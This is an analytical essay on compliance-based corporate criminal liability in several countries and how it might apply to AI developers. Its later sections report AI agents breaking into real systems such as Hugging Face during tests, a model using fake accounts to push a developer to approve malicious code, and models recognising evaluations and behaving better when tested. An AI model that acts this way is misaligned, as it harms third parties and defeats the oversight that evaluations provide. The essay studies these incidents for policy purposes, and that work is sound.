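While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but they must still be fit to take over if the car signals them to. A licensed operator has further duties for services with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, such as driverless taxis.

If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as running a red light, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction. The regulator can then require the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. The regulator does not have to show what the software intended or which engineer was careless. A hacking offence for AI agents that required only unauthorized access would likewise be triggered by the act alone.

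The Act's criminal offences for companies mainly cover giving the regulator false safety information or withholding information they should disclose. The penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. This gives the regulator a better chance of learning about a danger before a crash, but the threat of prosecution works only if investigators can discover what a company has left out. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how well it works.

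The Act would probably not have protected the driver in Tempe. Uber's car was a prototype that needed a person to watch the road, and in Britain the safety driver of such a car remains legally responsible for it. As with Italy's new offence, the strictest duties apply to products in use, while other laws cover much of the testing.

### What AI agents in general lack

Knight, Commonwealth Bank and Citigroup all needed official permission to do business, so before anything went wrong, the authorities knew who was responsible and could threaten to restrict or end that permission. No general law requires a company to get a licence before it runs an AI agent.

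The three financial companies also had defined duties. Some were exact, like the deadline of 10 business days, while others required reasonable controls over a particular activity. Such a duty would be harder to write for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list every harmful thing it might do. But the failures at Knight and Citigroup mostly involved ordinary controls that would suit many kinds of agent. Staff ignored alerts, limits were missing or too high, and at Knight nobody had clear instructions for shutting the system down. A law could require companies to respond to alerts, set suitable limits and write shutdown instructions without predicting what an agent will do.

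Finally, the financial companies' supervisors had regular access to information. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticized Citigroup's trading controls since 2018 and could cite warnings from the company's own auditors. It treated the failures as more serious because Citigroup had known about them. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI could limit what outside researchers examined.

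A supervisor with access can still fail to prevent harm. Citigroup's mistaken order came four years after the first warnings about its controls, and AUSTRAC took nearly three years to notice that thousands of reports were missing. Supervisors can also become too close to the companies they oversee, and licensing requirements can protect established companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork.

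Rite Aid, by contrast, needed no licence to use facial recognition, and no regulator was checking how well the technology worked. The FTC alleges that the company stopped only when it learned that the press was about to report on the practice. Rite Aid's data security was under closer watch because a 2010 FTC order required regular outside assessments. In 2020 and 2022, assessors told the company about failings in its oversight of suppliers, so the FTC had dated proof that it knew about them. General consumer law can therefore apply to a badly controlled AI system, as the attorneys general of Alabama and California hope to show, but enforcement may come years after the harm began.

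Some AI agents already fall under stricter rules because of the work they do. If a broker used an agent to place orders on an exchange, the market access rule would apply to it as it applied to Knight's software, even if the agent behaved unexpectedly. The largest gaps in regulation are for agents used outside regulated industries and for tests inside AI laboratories. Licensing every office assistant that can send an email would be unreasonable, but legislators could more easily require a licence for the few companies that run highly capable hacking models with the safeguards off. Those companies would have to monitor each test and let a regulator see the logs.

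## The enforcement record of compliance-based liability

Prosecutors bring few cases under organizational fault laws such as Decree 231 and the *Bribery Act 2010*, and courts very rarely excuse a company because it was well organized. Both facts matter to an AI developer deciding how much to spend on precautions, because a compliance defence is little use if nobody prosecutes or no court accepts it.

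### United Kingdom

The offence of failing to prevent bribery has applied since July 2011, and at least four companies have been convicted of it. The construction consultancy Sweett Group, the oil services company Petrofac and the commodity trader Glencore pleaded guilty. The fourth, Skansen Interiors, argued at trial that its procedures had been adequate, but the jury convicted it.

Skansen was an office refitting company with about 30 employees. Its managing director arranged to bribe a project manager who could steer London contracts worth £6 million to the company. The project manager had received £10,000 by the time Skansen's new chief executive became suspicious in 2014. The company stopped a further payment of £29,000, dismissed the people responsible and reported the bribery to the police.

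At its 2018 trial, Skansen argued that a small firm in one open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. Its policies told staff to be honest, its contracts prohibited bribery, and several people had to approve each payment. But it had no policy specifically about bribery and little evidence that it had drawn its staff's attention to the Act. The jury convicted the company. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* notes that Skansen was dormant by then, and the judge imposed no penalty because it had no money to pay one.

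Juries do not give reasons, so little can be learned from the verdict about how good a company's procedures must be. But it suggests that a company cannot rely on having stopped the last bribe if it missed the earlier ones, and that self-reporting does not guarantee leniency. An AI laboratory that missed its agents' first break-in, detected the second and confessed to both might be in a similar position.

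Most companies avoid a trial by making a deferred prosecution agreement. Alston & Bird (2026) count 13 such agreements by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, while New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) counts 12. The counts may differ because two agreements of July 2021, with Bluu and Tetris, share one statement of facts, according to *Deferred Prosecution Agreement (DPA)*, a list of British agreements. About ten of the 13 included a charge of failing to prevent bribery. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most other prosecutions, made a further agreement in 2023 with the gambling company Entain, which agreed to pay £585 million over bribery at its former Turkish business.

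These figures add up to roughly 15 companies in 15 years.

The latest agreement is with Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier that used agents to seek three public contracts in Algeria. The company will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) describes the agreement as the agency's first successful bribery case against a company since Glencore's £276 million penalty in 2022.

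Ultra received credit mainly for what it did after the alleged bribery. Alston & Bird report that the SFO praised its prompt self-reporting and its cooperation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* adds that the company had changed owners since the events, and that the later overhaul of its compliance program affected the negotiations.

A company's agreement can also survive the acquittal of the people involved. The engineering company Sarclad and the instrument maker Güralp made agreements that covered failure to prevent bribery, and juries later acquitted the individuals the SFO prosecuted over the same events. According to the list of agreements, a conviction in the 2021 case was the first successful prosecution of an individual connected to an agreement. The statute requires somebody to have committed bribery, but prosecutors do not have to prove this at trial when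 the company settles. An AI developer might likewise settle a weak case over its agents, leaving open the legal question of who committed the predicate offence.

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) may soon have to defend its view of adequate procedures before a jury. In April 2025 it charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent its American intermediaries from bribing officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016, allegedly for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. If the case is contested, it will be the agency's first jury trial for this offence, according to the SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* reports a trial date of June 2027, so jurors would be judging procedures more than a decade old.

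Such delays would be a particular problem with AI. The Ultra investigation took eight years, and one that long into the break-in at Hugging Face would end in 2034, when few people would remember what counted as a good sandbox in July 2026. Long investigations can also fail. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) notes that the SFO settled with Ultra in the same half-year that its prosecution of London Mining collapsed.

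The later British offences have an even shorter record. The tax evasion offence took effect in September 2017, but the tax authority did not bring its first charge until 2025, against an accountancy firm in Stockport. The trial is expected in 2027. The fraud offence covers only frauds committed since September 2025, so a lack of convictions would not yet mean much.

### Italy

Decree 231 covers far more offences than the British laws, and Italian prosecutors have used it far more often. But they use it unevenly, with modest results. Bernasconi's 2026 book, *Impresa e rischio penale*, opens with a chapter whose title describes the decree as turning 25 and not in good health. Bernasconi draws on a national research project covering convictions between 2002 and 2019 and charges between 2016 and 2019.

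In more than half of the proceedings, the prosecutor dropped the case or the court acquitted the company. Companies that lost usually paid a fine, which averaged about €23,000. Bans were rare. The minimum fine for Italy's new AI offence is about €155,000 before any discount, nearly seven times that average.

Most convictions concerned workplace safety, followed by offences against public administration. Environmental crime became the most common charge after legislators added it to the decree in 2011 and expanded it in 2015. This suggests that prosecutors respond when legislators create an offence they want to enforce.

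The Milan prosecutor's office, long the most active in this field, opened cases against 38 companies in 2015, 46 in 2016 and 29 in 2017. It opened 30 proceedings in 2020 and 17 in the first half of 2021. The office warned that the falling numbers might lead to the failure of an institution that had helped modernize Italian business. Among the large courts, Milan convicted the most companies, while Rome and Naples convicted few.

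Bernasconi attributes the low numbers partly to prosecutors' workload and habits. Before adding a company to a case, the prosecutor's staff must look it up in the business register, and a police officer must check whether the offence served the company's interest or advantage. By then the investigation may have slowed. Many prosecutors also care more about convicting the individual, and proceedings against companies last much longer than those against individuals. Prosecutors therefore tend to include the company only when the offence is serious, such as one that causes a death at work.

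The same problem would be worse in a case about an AI agent. Under current practice, the company is usually added to a case against a person. If investigators found no person to charge, they might never open a case to which they could add the company.

Italian business associations complain that the defence hardly ever works. Assonime argues in *Il progetto di riforma del D.lgs. 231/2001 del Ministero della Giustizia* (2026) that for about 20 years courts essentially did not apply the promised exemption for good organization. They tended to reason that if someone had committed an offence, the organizational model must have been inadequate. Confindustria, in *Prospettive di riforma della responsabilità "amministrativa" degli enti (disciplina 231)* (2025), calls the models' exempting effect "pressoché inesistente", or almost non-existent. Both associations want the law changed, so their judgment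 isn't neutral. Bernasconi's figures do not settle the matter, because they combine acquittals with dropped cases and do not show how many companies succeeded because of their models.

### The Impregilo litigation

The best-known successful defence, by Impregilo, took nearly 20 years. The company's chairman and chief executive replaced figures prepared by its departments and issued a false statement that could move its share price. Because this was market manipulation by senior executives, the company had to show, among other things, that they had fraudulently evaded its compliance model.

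The lower courts acquitted Impregilo, but Italy's highest criminal court overturned the acquittal in 2013. It held that the model left part of the process for preparing press statements without any control. Because there was no control to evade by deception, the two men had merely abused their power.

The Milan appeal court then acquitted the company again, and prosecutors appealed. The top court upheld the acquittal in November 2021, in a judgment published in 2022. It now considered that the model had left the two leaders a tolerable amount of freedom. They had secretly agreed to falsify the figures, and had acted too quickly for the supervisory body or the board to intervene. This was fraud against the rest of the company.

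The two rulings differ on how far a company must control its own leaders. If nobody can change a press statement without a second department's approval, the chief executive cannot easily lie to investors, but he may also be unable to run the company. Bernasconi thinks the final judgment left wide open which controls would be adequate against this kind of offence. He also calls the case the only significant Italian one on fraudulent evasion by senior people.

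The judgment's rule on causation may matter more than the acquittal. A court should decide whether the particular control that failed led to the offence, and should not reject the whole compliance model because of any gap. Bernasconi gives the example of a supervisory body that lacks independence, a defect that should defeat the company's defence only if it contributed to the crime. Similarly, an AI laboratory could keep its defence despite an out-of-date whistleblowing procedure if the procedure had nothing to do with an agent's escape, but a decision not to monitor the test would remain a serious problem.

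Assonime agrees that the judgment changed how courts assess models and restored some corporate trust in the defence. Bernasconi is more cautious, because the decree's wording still places the burden on the company and a later court could read it differently.

### Milan's substitute

Some Italian prosecutors have also used the anti-mafia code to punish bad organization. The code lets courts place a business under judicial administration if it has helped people suspected of certain crimes. The Milan court has done this in several cases to fashion companies whose subcontractors exploited workers. According to Assonime, the court blamed the companies for negligently failing to check who made their goods and in what conditions. Bernasconi describes similar action over the exploitation of delivery riders during the pandemic.

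In these cases, the fashion company's failure to check its supply chain was enough for the court to impose the measure. The offenders worked elsewhere in the chain, and the court did not need to find that anyone inside the company had committed a crime. This comes closer than Decree 231 to what a prosecutor would want after an AI agent caused harm. But the measure still depends on a person under suspicion, so it would not apply to harm caused by software alone.

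It also gives the company weaker protection than a criminal trial. Bernasconi considers it a good idea that needs stronger safeguards for defendants, while Assonime sees a risk that such measures will make Decree 231 less central. Prosecutors who find one law slow and demanding may use another instead, and statistics about the first law won't include much of what they do.

Foreign bribery cases show a different weakness in enforcement. The OECD's *Despite notable achievements, concerning issues impede Italy's further progress* (2022) praises Italy for bringing a significant number of cases but criticizes the high rate of dismissals. The OECD's working group, in which 44 countries review one another's enforcement, blamed judges for not considering all the circumstantial evidence together and for demanding too much proof of the corrupt agreement. The same approach to evidence would hinder AI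 cases, where evidence of poor organization may consist of many small failures by different teams.

### Switzerland and Australia

On 31 January 2025 Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court convicted the commodity trader Trafigura under the primary form of article 102, because the company had not taken all reasonable measures to prevent the bribery of an Angolan official between 2009 and 2011. It was the court's first trial of a company for bribing foreign officials. The judges also convicted Trafigura's former chief operating officer, so the case did not test whether a company can be guilty when no human is.

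The court fined Trafigura 3 million francs, out of a possible 5 million, and ordered it to hand over about $145 million in profit. Swiss prosecutors had already reached similar results without a trial. In 2019 the oil trader Gunvor paid 94 million francs over bribery in Africa, and only 4 million of that was a fine.

These cases suggest that the low Swiss maximum fine matters less when an offence is profitable, because the profit can be confiscated. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may earn its developer nothing, and the developer would then face at most the fine of 5 million francs.

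Most Swiss convictions of companies for foreign bribery have come through summary penalty orders. The prosecutor writes the order, and it becomes a judgment if nobody objects. The procedure is quick, but it gives courts few chances to explain which measures are reasonable. When Swiss Post fought its case, it won because prosecutors could not prove that an employee had committed an offence.

Australia's provisions on corporate culture have the smallest enforcement record of all. The Australian Law Reform Commission reported in 2020 that they had hardly been used. This is partly because Parliament excluded the Criminal Code's rules on companies from several major business statutes, including much of the law on financial services and competition, so prosecutors could not rely on corporate culture under those statutes.

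### United States

Between 1992 and 2021, US federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations. Only 11 received a lower culpability score, which reduces the recommended fine, for having an effective compliance program. These figures come from *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review for the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges use.

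The comparison of 11 with 4,946 exaggerates how rarely the defence works. Judges applied the fine guidelines to only 2,421 of these organizations, because the guidelines exclude environmental and some other offences and many defendants could not pay. Only 398 of the sentenced organizations had any program. Even so, the 11 are less than half a percent of the organizations to which judges applied the guidelines, and about 3% of the 398 with a program.

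In 2021, the last year of the review, more than half of the sentenced organizations reported having a compliance program, so a program alone evidently does not keep a company out of court.

Six of the 11 successful organizations had fewer than 50 employees. In seven of the 11 cases, the judge also raised the score because senior people had taken part in the offence or tolerated it. None of the 11 had reported the offence to the authorities. The court documents do not describe the programs fully enough to show what made them effective, so a company cannot learn much from these examples.

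The newest figures are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers 110 organizations sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year. Judges applied the fine guidelines to 36 of them and credited one with an effective compliance program.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective compliance program may contribute to prosecutions, since about 90% of sentenced organizations had no program. The inference is weak without a comparison group. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law.

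### The counts compared

| Country and law | Cases against companies | Companies that benefited from their precautions |
|---|---|---|
| UK, failure to prevent bribery | At least 4 convictions and about 11 deferred prosecution agreements since 2011 | The jury in the Skansen trial rejected the defence |
| UK, failure to prevent tax evasion | First charge in 2025 | No trial before 2027 expected in that case |
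| Italy, Decree 231 | Milan opened cases against 29 to 46 companies a year from 2015 to 2017; over half of proceedings nationally ended in dismissal or acquittal | Very few according to business groups; Impregilo is the leading case |
| Switzerland, article 102 | Mostly summary penalty orders; Trafigura convicted at trial in 2025 | Swiss Post won, but because nobody had committed the offence |
| Australia, corporate culture | No case taken through trial to judgment in about 25 years | No such ruling |
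| United States, federal sentencing | 4,946 organizations from 1992 to 2021; 110 in fiscal 2025 | 11 from 1992 to 2021; 1 in fiscal 2025 |

The rows count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the countries. The American figure includes every kind of federal crime, while the British one covers a single offence. If a defendant took good precautions, American courts reduce the fine, whereas British and Italian courts can acquit.

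### Unused laws and quiet settlements

Low numbers could mean that the laws deter companies from offending, that prosecutors neglect the laws, or that prosecutors resolve most cases without a trial.

Neglect explains much of the Italian record. Deterrence is unlikely to be the main reason for the low numbers, because it would have to work much better in Rome and Naples than in Milan. Economic differences account for some of the gap, since the national study found more convictions in areas with higher incomes and more medium-sized and large companies. But Brescia, an industrial province with about 117,000 businesses, had almost no cases. Lawyers and judges who met there in 2024 to discuss local experience of the decree cited only judgments from Milan.

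Australia also fits this explanation, though there the law's vagueness and limited reach made neglect almost inevitable.

Settlement explains more in the UK, Switzerland and the United States. British agreements outnumber convictions for failing to prevent bribery by nearly three to one. American prosecutors have made several hundred agreements to defer or drop charges against companies since 2000, and the Sentencing Commission's figures exclude these unless the case later ended in a conviction. About 93% of the organizations that were sentenced had pleaded guilty.

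Settlement also helps to explain why only 11 organizations earned credit. Since 1999 federal prosecutors have considered a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. A company with an excellent program may therefore receive a settlement agreement, or face no further action, and never reach sentencing, where a judge could credit the program. The companies that do reach sentencing are disproportionately those whose programs prosecutors found unconvincing. The number of companies that benefit from their programs before being charged is unknown, so the sentencing statistics cannot show whether good programs usually help.

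A British judge must approve a deferred prosecution agreement in open court, and the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) normally publishes the facts, but a decision not to charge may leave no public trace. To speed up negotiations, the SFO gave company boards a direct line to its head of legal services in October 2026, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*.

A quick settlement would be cheaper for an AI developer than a trial and would probably improve the developer's controls sooner, but it would give others little guidance on the legal standard. After 15 years of the British bribery offence, no court has yet explained, in a reasoned judgment after a contested trial, which procedures are adequate. If prosecutors settled the first AI cases in the same way, other developers would have to guess from a few pages of agreed facts how much containment or monitoring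 was enough.

### Evidence of deterrence

Court statistics cannot show how many offences a law prevented. The number of organizations sentenced in the United States fell from 304 in 2000 to 90 in 2021, but Grilli and colleagues warn that sentencing data cannot fully measure how common corporate crime is. Prosecutors may have settled more cases or brought fewer.

A better approach is to look for changes in companies' behaviour. Stefan Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017) used the passage of the *Bribery Act 2010* as a natural experiment. British companies that did business in highly corrupt regions lost value on the stock market and later expanded less in those regions. Investors evidently expected the Act to cost these companies money, long before any court had convicted a company of failing to prevent bribery.

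But the study measures bribery only indirectly, through business activity. A company that leaves a corrupt market has reduced its risk without necessarily improving its controls. An AI laboratory could similarly cancel its most dangerous tests, which would prevent escapes but leave it knowing less about its models.

In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tried to measure bribery itself by surveying foreign companies in Vietnam. Since managers rarely admit to bribery, they gave each company a list of activities and asked only how many it had engaged in. Only some lists included paying a bribe, so the difference between the average answers showed roughly what share of companies had paid one. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews of how countries enforced its anti-bribery convention, bribery fell among companies from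 member countries compared with companies from other countries.

The member countries had already signed the convention, so the change suggests that pressure to enforce a law matters more than having one. Jensen and Malesky, with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, later found signs that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more once competitors from member countries bribed less, which may have offset part of the benefit. Strict rules for AI developers in a few countries could similarly help developers elsewhere that take fewer precautions.

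The evidence on companies' procedures is less favourable to the UK Bribery Act. In a government survey of 500 small and medium-sized exporters, published in 2015, about two-thirds had heard of the Act or its corporate offence. Just over 40% said they had procedures to prevent bribery, most often ordinary financial controls. The survey had no comparable figures from before the Act, so it cannot show how many companies adopted those procedures because of the Act.

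Bribery may also remain profitable even where enforcement is strongest. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in *Foreign Bribery: Incentives and Enforcement* (2017) that American authorities caught about 6% of the listed companies that paid bribes abroad. At that rate, average penalties would have had to be about nine times higher to remove the incentive to bribe. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many companies bribe without getting caught, a number nobody can observe directly.

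*What Works?* (2016), a broader review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of 58 studies of corporate deterrence. It found little consistent effect from any single measure, such as a new law or a punishment. Combinations worked better, especially when regulators inspected companies regularly and helped them comply. AI laboratories have so far faced few such inspections, and prosecution years after an incident cannot replace those inspections.

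## How companies game a compliance defence

A company that wants a compliance defence can improve its controls or just the paperwork that describes them, which usually costs less. American scholars were already studying this paperwork in the 1980s, and it became more valuable to companies in 1991, when federal sentencing rules started to reward compliance programs. Judges can read documents far more easily than they can observe what staff do every day, so they face the same difficulty with AI developers' safety frameworks and risk reports as with the ethics codes and training courses in those studies.

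### Paper programs

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) explains why companies build paper programs, which exist in documents but change little in practice. A judge can easily check whether a company has a code of conduct, but can rarely tell whether the code works, especially once an offence has happened. A company that profits from illegal conduct can therefore copy the visible parts of a good program and keep breaking the law. Honest companies also have to pay for these visible parts, in case one of their employees offends.

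Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of compliance program that the American sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that such programs deterred lawbreaking. In one, M. Cash Mathews examined the actions four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little connection between codes of conduct and violations. In another, Marie McKendall and colleagues found that companies whose programs had more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated workplace safety violations, the kind managers are most likely to know about. The researchers speculated that some companies were using their programs to hide what management had done.

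Also, companies already in trouble with the safety regulator may have been more likely to build programs. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want their staff to obey the law. Her evidence shows that a court learns little from the mere existence of a program, but not that every program is useless.

### Vague and rewritten safety frameworks

A safety framework becomes a paper program if its wording can fit whatever the developer decides to do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently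 for long periods. It also said it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project complained again in September, and OpenAI again said it had complied. California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in does not cite SB 53, so it may leave both allegations unresolved. Judges often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and they could treat an unclear framework the same way. That would be harder in a criminal trial, because doubts normally favour the defendant.

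A developer can also rewrite its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also says Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

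Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and its early support for SB 53. Developers do need flexibility, since a promise made in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law. If the developer puts its stricter promises in a separate document, it may be free to break them, provided it has not misled the public.

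Developers can similarly adjust thresholds, because they usually write them and decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

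A court can limit this kind of gaming by judging each decision under the version of the framework in force at the time, and by asking why the company later changed it. SB 53 helps a little, because it requires a developer to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But a developer with good lawyers would loosen the rule long before it needed to, and would give a scientific-sounding reason for the change.

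### Blame that moves down the company

Suppose the haulage company's lawyers give the police the tanker's location records and help them convict the driver. Prosecutors thank the company for its cooperation and take no action against it, and it goes on paying its drivers by the load.

Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that American sentencing rules reward companies for presenting an offender as a "wayward" subordinate. The rules judge a company's culpability, and the quality of its compliance program, largely by whether top managers took part in the offence. Laufer compares compliance to insurance. Once a company has bought enough of it to shift the risk of liability onto its employees, it has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

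He argues mainly from legal history and how prosecutors behave. He notes that small private businesses account for more than 95% of corporate convictions each year, while large public companies usually face civil or administrative proceedings. This is weak evidence for his theory, because small businesses are also far more numerous and less able to pay for a long defence.

An AI laboratory may have no driver to blame, but it can still shift the blame to a contractor, a faulty setting or the model. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's fuller explanation, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),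 from the end of August, attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

One outside partner built all four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems by mistake. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic still had to make sure the partner's environments were closed.

Blaming the model can mislead in another way. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the claim that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in July. The agents were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them, and people had reduced the agents' refusals and relied on containment that failed.

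Signatories of the European code of practice promise to put a senior person in charge of each serious risk. A company can satisfy that on paper by appointing a head of risk who has no power to stop a test. A court would learn more from asking what happened the last time that person objected to something than from looking at their title.

### Judges who accept a policy as proof

In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the victim unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. According to Krawiec, many lower courts have treated a written policy as enough, although the Supreme Court never said it was. In a 2002 Tennessee case, a state agency won without a trial because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the victim had not used,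 and a two-hour training session.

*Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000) is a more worrying precedent for the liability of AI laboratories. An employee had complained informally to three managers about harassment. The appeals court held that the company did not know about it, because its policy named other people to receive complaints. If a court applied that reasoning to OpenAI, a warning about agents using a forbidden message board might not count as the company's knowledge unless it had reached the official inbox. A written procedure would then protect the company by limiting what it legally knew.

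In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues measured how common such deference was in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to infer that an employer had treated people fairly because it had structures such as a grievance procedure. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little clout.

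Edelman argues that when a law is vague, personnel managers and lawyers invent procedures that seem to satisfy it, other companies copy them, and the procedures become normal. Judges who need a standard then treat those procedures as the legal standard. AI law could easily develop the same way. California already lets each developer design its own framework, and under the Italian reform bill, a compliance model that follows a trade association's guidelines would be presumed to have the right contents.

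Criminal judges have so far been harder to persuade with a compliance program, as the American sentencing figures suggest. Prosecutors may be more likely to accept a cosmetic program, because they assess programs in private. Both could guard against this by asking for proof that a control has had an effect. They could ask an AI developer to name a test that its monitors stopped, or a release that its framework delayed. If it could name none, its framework might be cosmetic. A cynical developer would prepare for the question by arranging a few delays that barely affect its business.

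### Counting activity instead of results

In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the US Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School describe a more innocent failure, in which companies measure what is easy to count. For example, companies report that nearly all their employees completed an anti-bribery course, but this doesn't show that the employees would refuse to pay a bribe. Chen and Soltes cite a survey in which only about 70% of companies tried to measure whether their programs worked, and only about a third of those were confident in their measures.

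The survey shows poor measurement rather than actual harm, and much of the article draws on its authors' experience. They recommend choosing measures that match what each control is meant to achieve. Soltes later tested whistleblower hotlines this way by submitting reports of misconduct to those of nearly 250 companies, and found that about a fifth had some obstacle to reporting. A company whose hotline did not work could still have truthfully told a court that it had one.

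AI developers also rely on weak measures. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, which METR reviewed separately.

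Benchmark results are harder for outsiders to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests that companies use to measure alignment. A developer can cause this unintentionally by adjusting a model until it passes every test, and the passes are then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Outsiders could keep a set of tests secret, but a developer that can choose its examiner may choose one whose tests its models already pass.

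A more basic problem is that a company's methods may not detect the risks it reports on. Anthropic's August 2026 report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

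In a trial about organizational fault, the last two findings would hurt Anthropic more than the agreement about low risk would help it. A low result is poor evidence of care if the company's methods might produce one even when the risk is high. And a developer has not shown that it is well organized just because its models cannot yet do catastrophic harm.

### Models that recognize a test

From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave better under testing without anyone intending it. A developer could then present the test results to a court in good faith and still mislead it.

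This question arose in 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

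A court would need to know which explanation was right, because only the first reflects well on the developer. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. The internet connection that made the institute's exercise realistic also let the model reach real people, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. Another approach is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use. A developer could defeat checks that rely on a model's written reasoning by training the model not to mention that it has recognized a test, even though it might still behave differently when it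 does recognize one.

### Internal use outside the rules

If the rules apply only to released models, a developer can avoid them by keeping its riskiest work internal. This is why Calvin objected to a compliance framework that placed no binding requirements on internal use. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, according to its August report, but it also disclosed a lapse, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists as an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

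Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting this, because outsiders have had few other ways to find out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use themselves. The study ran in February and March 2026, and each company had to agree to take part.

Legislators can extend the rules to internal use, as California partly has, but they then have to define it. A developer might call an agent an experiment, or time a powerful new model to finish training just after a risk report's cut-off date. METR published its November review of Anthropic's July models nearly four months after the cut-off, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. Continuous monitoring would remove the need for a cut-off, but it produces far more records than people can read.

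### Compliance records written by AI

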